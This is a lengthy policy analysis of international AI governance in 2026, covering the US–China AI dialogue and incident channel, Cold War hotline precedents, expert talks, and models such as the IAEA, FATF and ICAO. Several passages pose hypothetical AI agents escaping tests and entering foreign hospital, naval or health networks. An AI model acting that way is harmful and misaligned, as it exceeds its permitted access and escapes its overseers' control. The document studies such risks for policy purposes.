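Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's aims on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping the technology under human control. The exchange on testing could matter a great deal because China is not a member of the network of safety institutes. Bessent added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

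### Shenzhen: one meeting, several accounts

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They did not publish a joint text on AI. The American account of the meeting comes from interviews, and the Chinese one from a short official report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two governments had also issued separate statements about the September agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

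| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next round (September) | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| AI safety (Shenzhen) | "Minimum guardrails", which the leaders did not define | Closer coordination on safety risks, with AI always under human control |
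| Military AI (Shenzhen) | People should always take part in military decisions | No mention |

The two governments' September accounts match on substance. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The difference in terms is harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology when they report an incident.

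The Shenzhen accounts differ more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that the leaders "didn't get into the definition". The next day Bessent described a more specific result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying first that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person.

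The second version is much narrower. It would allow an officer to launch a swarm of drones that choose their own targets. Either version would extend the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons, but so far only one government has described it in public. Xi's call for human control of AI is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count talks around the summit as the round. But neither Bessent's reported remarks afterwards nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session, and neither government appears to have published a list of participants or a result. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the two countries next discuss what developers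 must do before they release a system. A caption in the commentary still described the round as set for November.

### What the incident channel still needs

A working channel needs a threshold for alerts, named staff, a time limit and protection for secrets. Little about any of these is public.

| Part | Question to settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which events require an alert? | "Serious" incidents, with runaway agents as one example of a major risk |
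| Staff | Who sends and receives it? | Who led the September talks, but not who will run the channel |
| Time limit | How soon must it arrive? | Bessent wants "prompt" warnings |
| Secrets | What may the sender leave out? | Nothing |

Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that this was still unclear. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people involved on the Chinese side. It also lists this among the questions that remained for November: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report.

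The threshold for an alert is hard to set because many incidents start small. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese hospital's network, but does nothing there for two days. If the rule covers only actual harm, the United States doesn't have to report the escape until the hospital's systems fail. A better rule would require an alert whenever a developer loses control of an agent and cannot rule out that it has reached the other country.

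Bessent speaks of each side warning about incidents involving "its" models, but a government can hardly watch every copy of an openly released model. Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their models, so a gang in a third country could download one and use it to attack an American bank without the Chinese government knowing. It would be more realistic to require each government to report the incidents it knows about.

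Finding the right staff may be even harder. Asia Society argues that in both countries, authority and the skill to test models belong to different people. Bessent has Trump's confidence but only a small staff, and the Treasury is new to AI. CAISI, the American testing institute, has the most experience with frontier models, but the White House pushed out its new director after four days in April. In June, officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. China divides the work among several ministries, security agencies and expert bodies, none of which has clear authority to judge the risk of a frontier model.

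The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, has technical skill and experience handling secrets. Since April 2024 it has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top secret setting. Asia Society suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear dangers could be a manageable first subject for technical talks, because neither country wants such weapons to spread. Cyber attacks are a more sensitive subject, because each government suspects the other of carrying them out.

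The same suspicion makes it hard to decide what to disclose. If thieves copy an American model's weights, Washington may want Beijing to watch for attacks that use the stolen copy. But Washington may also suspect that Chinese intelligence ordered the theft. If so, alerting Beijing would reveal that the United States had discovered it. The two governments could handle this by agreeing on a short standard message that gives the type of event, the systems at risk and the steps that stop the damage, without revealing the model's design or the sender's sources of information.

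### Hotlines and unanswered calls

Berkowitz mentions comparisons between the incident channel and the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The actual line between Washington and Moscow carried written messages. The two governments opened it in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when letters between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. Operators on both sides tested the line every hour, so they knew it worked and somebody was there.

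During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help a damaged US ship. The Soviet Union could otherwise have mistaken the flights for an attack. An AI channel might prevent a similar error. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily misread cyber incidents involving AI as deliberate escalation.

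The record between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, and for hours American officials could not reach a senior Chinese counterpart by phone. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call with China's defence minister, although the two defence ministries had had a direct telephone link for about 15 years. Chinese officials had the equipment to talk but were unwilling to do so before their leaders had settled on a position, or at all.

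An AI incident could do a lot of damage during such a silence, because an agent can keep spreading while officials wait for permission to speak. The two governments could therefore allow technical staff to send and acknowledge a first alert without political approval, and test the line on a fixed schedule. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency.

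An AI hotline would also rely on private companies more than the Cold War line did. The pilots in 1967 worked for the American government, while engineers at a private company will probably be the first to notice an escaped agent. If the company tells Washington a week late, the warning to Beijing will be late too, however good the hotline is. The hotline therefore depends on each country's rules for its own developers.

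A government that had launched a cyberattack could also use the channel to claim that an AI agent had acted by accident. An alert would be more convincing if it contained facts the other side could check, such as the internet addresses the agent was using and when it first appeared.

The two governments may soon have a second line to maintain. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials would naturally use the military line if an autonomous drone fired on a ship, but they might disagree about which line to use if an AI agent in a company's test got into a naval base's computers. Connecting the two lines would help.

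### Unofficial talks among experts

Scholars and former officials from the two countries had been discussing these problems long before 2026, in unofficial meetings often called Track II talks. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's security centre have run one such dialogue on AI since 2019, and their work includes a shared glossary of AI terms. Leading scientists from China and Western countries also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed, among other limits, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

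The official dialogue needs something like the glossary, because American and Chinese officials cannot agree on when to report a "loss of control" if they use the phrase for different events. The Chinese commentary on the November agenda also puts common definitions of serious risk first.

Tsinghua scholars have made practical suggestions for the official talks. One of them, whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China, considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends work on narrow subjects, including scenario exercises and exchanges on testing. In an exercise, both sides might receive the same scenario, in which an AI agent from Hangzhou has shut down payments in Ohio. Participants would write down whom they would call and what they would reveal, then compare answers. They could discover a missing contact or a misunderstood term in an afternoon, without an actual emergency.

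Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Unofficial experts can propose this more freely than a minister can, because nobody treats their words as a concession. However, they cannot commit their governments, and they lack access to the classified tests that would make an exchange on frontier models most useful. People who attend unofficial meetings for years are also probably more open to cooperation than the officials who have to approve it.

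### The case for letting two governments lead

An agreement between the two countries would cover most of the computers that can train a frontier model. They can also discuss military AI, which the Panel, the Dialogue and WAICO all exclude. And they can move fast, as they did when the incident channel went from an American proposal to an agreement between the leaders in about a week, though they managed this by leaving out nearly all the details.

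Experts disagree about how far such talks should go. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some limits on AI development in both countries. Triolo suggested a crisis-management mechanism with red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander considered both ideas too ambitious for the first phase, and recommended that specialists simply share their methods for testing and reducing risks. The September agreement went somewhat further than they expected, since it includes a permanent channel, which was part of Triolo's suggestion. But their advice to involve specialists still holds, because without them there will be nobody to judge an alert sent through the channel.

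The talks depend heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the countries would never have a problem, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). That kind of rapport can get an agreement through two bureaucracies quickly, but officials will need another reason to stay in contact in 2030, because leaders change and the Geneva talks did not continue after a change of US president.

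Other disputes could also interrupt the talks. In August 2022 China cancelled several military meetings with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A channel that closes during a political crisis would be unavailable when the risk of misreading an accident is highest. The two governments could promise to keep the channel open whatever else they suspend, and test it regularly to check that both sides are keeping the promise.

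Chips are a more constant source of friction. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China and on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. Looser controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips and AI safety separate, so that neither side trades safety for chips. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks at the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that this is possible. Keeping them separate would be harder in talks about limits on frontier models, because China might see any limit as another way to preserve the American lead.

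Trump's opposition to global rules also limits what the talks can achieve. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and in Shenzhen he said he would not allow strong regulation. He could still agree to alerts or an exchange of test methods without contradicting either remark. A verified limit on training runs would be harder for him to accept, because he would have to defend foreign inspections at home.

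The talks also exclude all other countries. If a Chinese company's AI agent disabled cranes in Rotterdam, Beijing might warn Washington under the new arrangement, but nothing the two governments have published would require either to tell the Dutch. MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue could later grow into a wider network of specialised officials. A simpler first step would be a rule allowing whoever receives an alert to pass it on to any country in danger. The United States could do this through its links with allied cyber agencies, and China could warn its partners in WAICO. Governments with ties to neither would still need another source of warnings.

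## The debate on one lead forum or several

Well over a dozen forums, counting the channel between Washington and Beijing, now deal with some part of AI security. Some scholars and company heads prefer a single body in charge, while others think several forums should divide the work. Researchers had put forward both views by 2019, before most of these forums existed, so the forums' record since then is a fair test of both views.

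### 2020: for and against a central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) look for lessons in how governments have organised trade, environmental protection and arms control. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most international trade, while hundreds of separate and sometimes overlapping agreements cover the environment.

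A central body has more authority. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. Scattered forums can also undo each other's work. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to correct this.

One body is also cheaper to run and easier for small countries to attend. In July 2026 an official who wanted to follow AI governance in person had to go to the UN's Dialogue, the ITU's summit and China's conference in Shanghai within about two weeks. Each forum also has to find its own AI experts, who are scarce.

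The main drawback of one lead forum is that large institutions are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. Talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. Cihon and colleagues expected talks on AI to be especially slow, because a few states hold most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do. The Council of Europe's treaty had one ratification two years after it opened for signature, which fits this expectation. China and its partners wrote the WAICO treaty in less than a year, but it requires very little of its members.

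A weak central body may do more harm than a slow one. A public failure can discredit later attempts, and a weak body that survives without achieving much may become what the paper calls "a blockade against better efforts". Something like this has happened with autonomous weapons, where the slow talks in Geneva became Russia's reason for holding back the Security Council.

Cihon and colleagues did not choose between one lead forum and several, but advised governments to watch whether the forums contradicted each other, cooperated, and filled gaps without being told to. Outright contradictions are still rare, mainly because few forums have written rules precise enough to contradict. Cooperation is reasonably good, as when the G7 assigned the OECD to run its company questionnaire. The forums have been much worse at filling gaps, since no permanent body took over the Seoul commitments.

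*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a 2025 study that coded more than a hundred AI institutions and found that many were in Europe and that they differed little in function. If so many bodies do similar work while no body is responsible for some tasks, governments are probably creating forums where it is easy to do so.

Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, returned to the subject in a 2025 book. According to the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the book rejects the search for a single blueprint and sees possibilities in a fragmented system. The essay objects that Maas often writes about what "we" should do, although states, international bodies and companies have different interests and very unequal power. A new central body would not make the United States accept rules it opposes, and the 2020 paper had itself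 warned that centralisation might solve the wrong problem if the real obstacle was geopolitical.

### 2023: four institutional models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) first identifies eight functions that need performing, then groups them into four possible institutions. Four of the functions concern the technology: safety research, agreement on risks and opportunities, development of frontier AI, and access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The team included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities.

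| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Nearest equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | IPCC | The Panel and the International AI Safety Report |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA, aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies | None, though several forums do parts of the work |
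| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | WAICO, which has promised access but not yet started work |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together for technical safety work | CERN | The network of safety institutes, without a shared laboratory |

Ho and colleagues thought that a commission with broad political representation might struggle to agree. Research on the risks of advanced AI was far thinner than the 14,000 papers from which 234 scientists had written a recent IPCC assessment. Ho and colleagues suggested that smaller and less formal panels might keep up better. Their doubts about agreement were somewhat too pessimistic, since the UN's Panel agreed on a report within weeks, though it was a cautious one.

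The missing governance organisation is a bigger problem. Standards committees, safety institutes and the OECD each do part of the work it would do, but none checks whether a country or company complies. Ho and colleagues describe several levels of monitoring, from self-reporting to reviews of national rules to inspections of large data centres. International forums have reached only self-reporting for frontier AI.

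Such an organisation would also need to give states a reason to join. The paper suggests access to AI models or computing power for members, or import restrictions on AI from countries without a certificate. The organisation's scope would be hard to define, because a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next. For urgent risks, the paper proposes letting a small group of frontier states act first, but warns that such a group may find it harder to bring in other countries later.

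A more basic difficulty for the collaborative is that sharing advanced AI more widely also spreads abilities that people can misuse. Ho and colleagues would therefore offer access as a reward for accepting rules. WAICO's listed functions include no such check on how members protect or use what they receive.

A joint safety project could pull researchers away from the companies that have the newest models, and those companies might refuse to let it study their systems. The institutes' network has avoided part of this problem because its staff stay in their own countries, but it still depends on companies for access to their systems.

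### 2024: two scientific reports instead of one

In March 2024, Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for several institutions with different memberships. It proposed that governments create some new bodies but more often extend the mandates of existing ones. In August, a larger group (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) worked out what this could mean for scientific assessment in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They drew on an expert workshop that Carnegie and Oxford University had held in July.

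They concluded that no single body could do the whole job, because the job's requirements conflict. Governments are more likely to accept a report if many of them take part, but wide participation slows the work. A broad scope interests more countries but leaves less room for frontier risks. Peer-reviewed research is the most reliable evidence, but companies hold much of the newest information, and it never appears in a journal.

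Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments approving a summary line by line, as they do for the IPCC. Independent scientists would publish a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year. This second report would inform the UN's work but have its own permanent host institution.

The paper compared three possible hosts for the yearly report:

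| Host | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Expertise and close contact with developers | Few members, and uncertain resources |
| OECD | Long experience of yearly technical reports | Reputation as a club of rich countries |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies | Independence and global reach | Funding that often comes project by project |

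The paper rated the network as strong at withstanding political disputes because its work was technical and its members were on friendly terms. That rating now looks too generous, since the United States stayed out of two of the network's first three joint tests. The yearly report exists, but no international organisation hosts it, and it still depends heavily on Britain.

The UN did almost the opposite of what the paper recommended. The members of its Panel write their report without government approval, an arrangement similar to that of the UN's committee on atomic radiation. Pouget and colleagues thought that model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. There are now two expert-led reports, which share a chair and some evidence, but no process that requires governments to agree on the findings.

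The UN's choice saved time. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, notes that the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and another two years to publish a report. Less than two years after governments promised to create the Panel, it published its preliminary report. But a minister can more easily ignore a text that no government approved. The Panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue's session in May 2027, where governments could at least say which findings they accept.

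### 2025: a network of networks

Kerry and colleagues applied the case for dividing the work among several forums to AI governance as a whole. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three OpenAI founders, including Sam Altman, had called for a body like the IAEA. Kerry and colleagues considered this premature and preferred a "network of networks", modelled on the internet, where traffic can take another route if one connection fails. Several forums can also try different methods at once, so governments can see which methods work.

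The G7 is the main example in the case for several forums. In 2016 Japan proposed that the group study AI, and the OECD took over the project, which led to the principles that the G20 later adopted. More recent events partly support the argument. The OECD continued the Hiroshima reporting framework after G7 leaders stopped mentioning it, and nine members of the institutes' network kept testing together without the United States. Under a single central body, the work might have stopped in either case.

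One weakness of the comparison with the internet is that no forum has to pick up a task that another has dropped, whereas common technical rules require internet equipment to pass traffic along. Kerry and colleagues themselves point out that engineers had to add security to the internet after building it, which is a worrying precedent for anyone who wants forums to handle stolen models and escaped agents.

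### 2026: new calls for a coordinator

In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a middle course, in which governments would combine the scattered initiatives in one framework with annexes they could negotiate and implement. The framework would cover a common approach to testing frontier models, fair access to AI, and compatible national rules. Separate annexes might let states agree on incident reports while still arguing about access. The Dialogue's first session did not start such a negotiation, but Guterres asked for a somewhat similar framework in November.

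The leading companies wanted stronger international coordination. On 8 June, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that would coordinate the main AI developers and make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). Anthropic had published a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

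Altman took the idea to the G7 summit in Évian nine days later. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), the executives and leaders discussed a forum the United States might run. In an article for the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman described it as a body of government representatives, independent experts and others that would set standards, analyse risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours more prescriptive rules, like those of the US aviation regulator.

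Linking access to rules is the best part of Altman's proposal, because it would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join. But it would also bring customers to OpenAI. China would be unlikely to accept American leadership. The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI's Chris Lehane, other leaders at Évian acknowledged that the United States could lead on standards, but this is a company's account of a private lunch. The American government argued at the Security Council in September against any new global structure, and has shown no wish to lead such a body.

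Tanner and colleagues report a more modest idea from an expert meeting on 23 July. One speaker, anonymous under the meeting's rules, thought the UN could best serve as the "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing bodies through the relationships it already has instead of writing new frameworks.

A small UN office could help coordinate the existing forums at little cost and without a treaty. It could list which forum does what, ask the OECD and the standards bodies to agree on one definition of an AI incident, and point out tasks that no forum has taken on. In 2025, such an office might have asked who was following up on the Seoul commitments. But the OECD and the safety institutes do not answer to the UN, so the office could only make requests. Authorities sometimes align their work without a higher authority directing them, as California and New York have done with their definitions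 of AI incidents.

### Choosing the easiest forum

The strongest argument against dividing the work among several forums is that states and companies can choose the least demanding one. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) notes that overlapping institutions are prone to this "forum shopping" and to uneven implementation. Cihon and colleagues give an example in which rich countries resisted UN trade talks on intellectual property and moved the subject to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. The United States led most of the successful moves of this kind.

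Forum shopping has begun in AI too. In 2026 the United States voted against the General Assembly's call for negotiations on autonomous weapons, then supported a voluntary text in Geneva, where every party has a veto. Companies also choose among forums. Anthropic signed the Paris declaration in November but was not on the OECD's May list of organisations that pledged to report under the revised Hiroshima framework. It may have had good reasons, but no forum could require it to explain its absence from the list.

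Moving to another forum can also get around a deadlock, as it did in the 1990s when campaigners against landmines left the stalled weapons convention and obtained a ban elsewhere. A single forum would not stop a powerful state from opting out, as the United States did when it declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. Having several forums is most dangerous for standards, because a developer could pick the easiest certificate and advertise it as proof of safety. It is less dangerous for warnings, where a second channel does little harm if both use the same definitions.

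*High vs. Low AGI* goes further and argues that better institutions cannot fix fragmentation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. According to the paper, commercial AI and strategically important AI follow different logics, so attempts to govern both together will run into obstacles that diplomacy cannot remove. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel is a modest counterexample because the two main rivals found a shared interest in a strategic matter, though they have yet to show that the channel works.

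### A map with two empty columns

Gaps in coverage are harder to defend than overlaps. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online map, sorts international initiatives under seven headings: red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, institutions and compliance. It lists none under emergency response or compliance. The map is undated, but it describes the UN's Panel and Dialogue as forthcoming, so it probably predates most of the events of 2026.

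For compliance the finding still holds at the global level. The EU can enforce its own AI Act, but no international body checks whether states or developers keep their promises on frontier AI. For emergency response the picture has changed a little:

| Stage of an emergency | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warning other countries | The United States and China have agreed on a channel but published no threshold; signatories of the Paris declaration promise to share warnings |
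| Judging how serious it is | Safety institutes test models together but have announced no emergency procedure |
| Stopping the damage | Cyber agencies can work together on attacks; no agreed plan covers an escaped agent |
| Helping countries without experts | The UN Secretary-General has proposed support for safety measures; governments have agreed on no emergency aid for AI |

The map is therefore out of date on warnings but mostly accurate otherwise. Researchers had seen the need early, and LawAI lists emergency response among its seven models for new institutions. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* argues for cross-border infrastructure and finds that coordination lags behind the growth in incidents.

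Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) looked at past crises and found that governments respond best when they can use institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist. It cites the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. This is a reason not to wait for one new organisation, because an emergency could come before governments have agreed on its statute.

Somebody also has to write the plan beforehand. Chatham House suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could draft protocols for cross-border AI incidents, since an organisation can adopt such tools without the agreement that a treaty needs. The office could list whom to contact, but it could not shut off a rogue agent's servers, so the protocol would need the support of the companies and cyber agencies that can.

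### The IAEA: inspection

Altman and others point to three older bodies as models. All three had American support from the start, which any global AI body would now lack. Each also had something states wanted: nuclear technology, access to foreign banks, or the right to fly abroad.

The IAEA began work in 1957 with the tasks of spreading peaceful nuclear technology and making sure that countries did not turn it into weapons. Under its standard agreements, countries that have renounced nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

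Offering help in exchange for inspections could also work for AI, because governments that want computing power and training might accept checks on how they use them. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring could examine big training runs without exposing secrets.

The inspections themselves would be harder to apply to AI. SiliconANGLE points out that outsiders can see very little of what happens inside a data centre. An inspector can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Inspectors would also have to cover more and more sites. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years,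 and many more organisations could afford it.

The largest difference is political. The United States, China and the other recognised nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only at sites they choose to offer, so the system mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons. AI inspections would need to start with the two leading powers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that many researchers consider it inappropriate to copy any single institution, partly because AI develops so quickly and private companies play such a large role.

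### The Financial Action Task Force: peer review and listing

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up to fight money laundering, shows how a small group can spread its rules. The task force has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Experts from other countries review each government's laws and visit the country to judge whether the laws work in practice. A country with serious weaknesses may go on a public "grey list" and have to report on its progress, while the worst cases go on a blacklist.

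Fear of being listed only partly explains why countries outside the task force adopt its standards. Ho and colleagues note that many do so because they consider the standards useful. The same could be true of rules for protecting model weights, which a government might want for its own companies anyway.

Peer review would suit AI quite well. Experts from Japan and Canada could examine how Britain supervises its developers without access to any models. This would improve on the OECD's questionnaires, in which companies describe themselves. Including civil society in writing the standards, as Brookings recommends, would make the reviews harder to dismiss as a deal between governments and companies.

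Listing is less promising because it works best against countries that depend on others. In 2016 the task force gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but it has never put the United States on its lists. An AI list would probably have as little effect on the United States or China, though it might work against smaller states that rent out computing power without asking who uses it. If chip suppliers and cloud companies avoided those states, anyone who stole a model would have fewer machines to run it on.

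### The International Civil Aviation Organization: standards and audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) comes closest of the three to being a universal body with technical authority. It grew out of a 1944 conference in Chicago and has 193 member states. Its standards cover matters such as pilot licences and airworthiness. A government that does not follow a standard has to tell ICAO how its rules differ, so that other countries know which rules apply there.

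Since 1999, ICAO has audited whether national authorities can supervise their own airlines, rather than inspecting every airline itself. States have an incentive to comply because other governments can close their airspace to flights from states that fall short.

An AI body could work the same way. It would check whether a national institute has enough skilled testers, can examine models before release, and acts on its findings. Companies would not have to give foreign auditors their model weights, which would remove one of the main objections to inspection. If governments trusted the audits, they could also accept each other's test results, as they accept each other's aviation certificates.

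However, few countries yet have an AI authority worth auditing, and most existing institutes cannot block a model's release. Aviation standards rest on decades of engineering and accident data, while AI testers have only begun to agree on methods. It is also far harder for a government to keep out an open-weight model that anyone can download than to turn away an aircraft.

AI incident investigations could also borrow a practice from aviation. When an airliner crashes, the country where it happened normally leads the investigation, and the country that built the plane has a right to take part. Under the same arrangement, Australia would lead the inquiry into the OpenAI agent that entered its health database, and American experts would take part. The investigators would need OpenAI's record of each step the agent took, so the US government would have to let the company hand it over.
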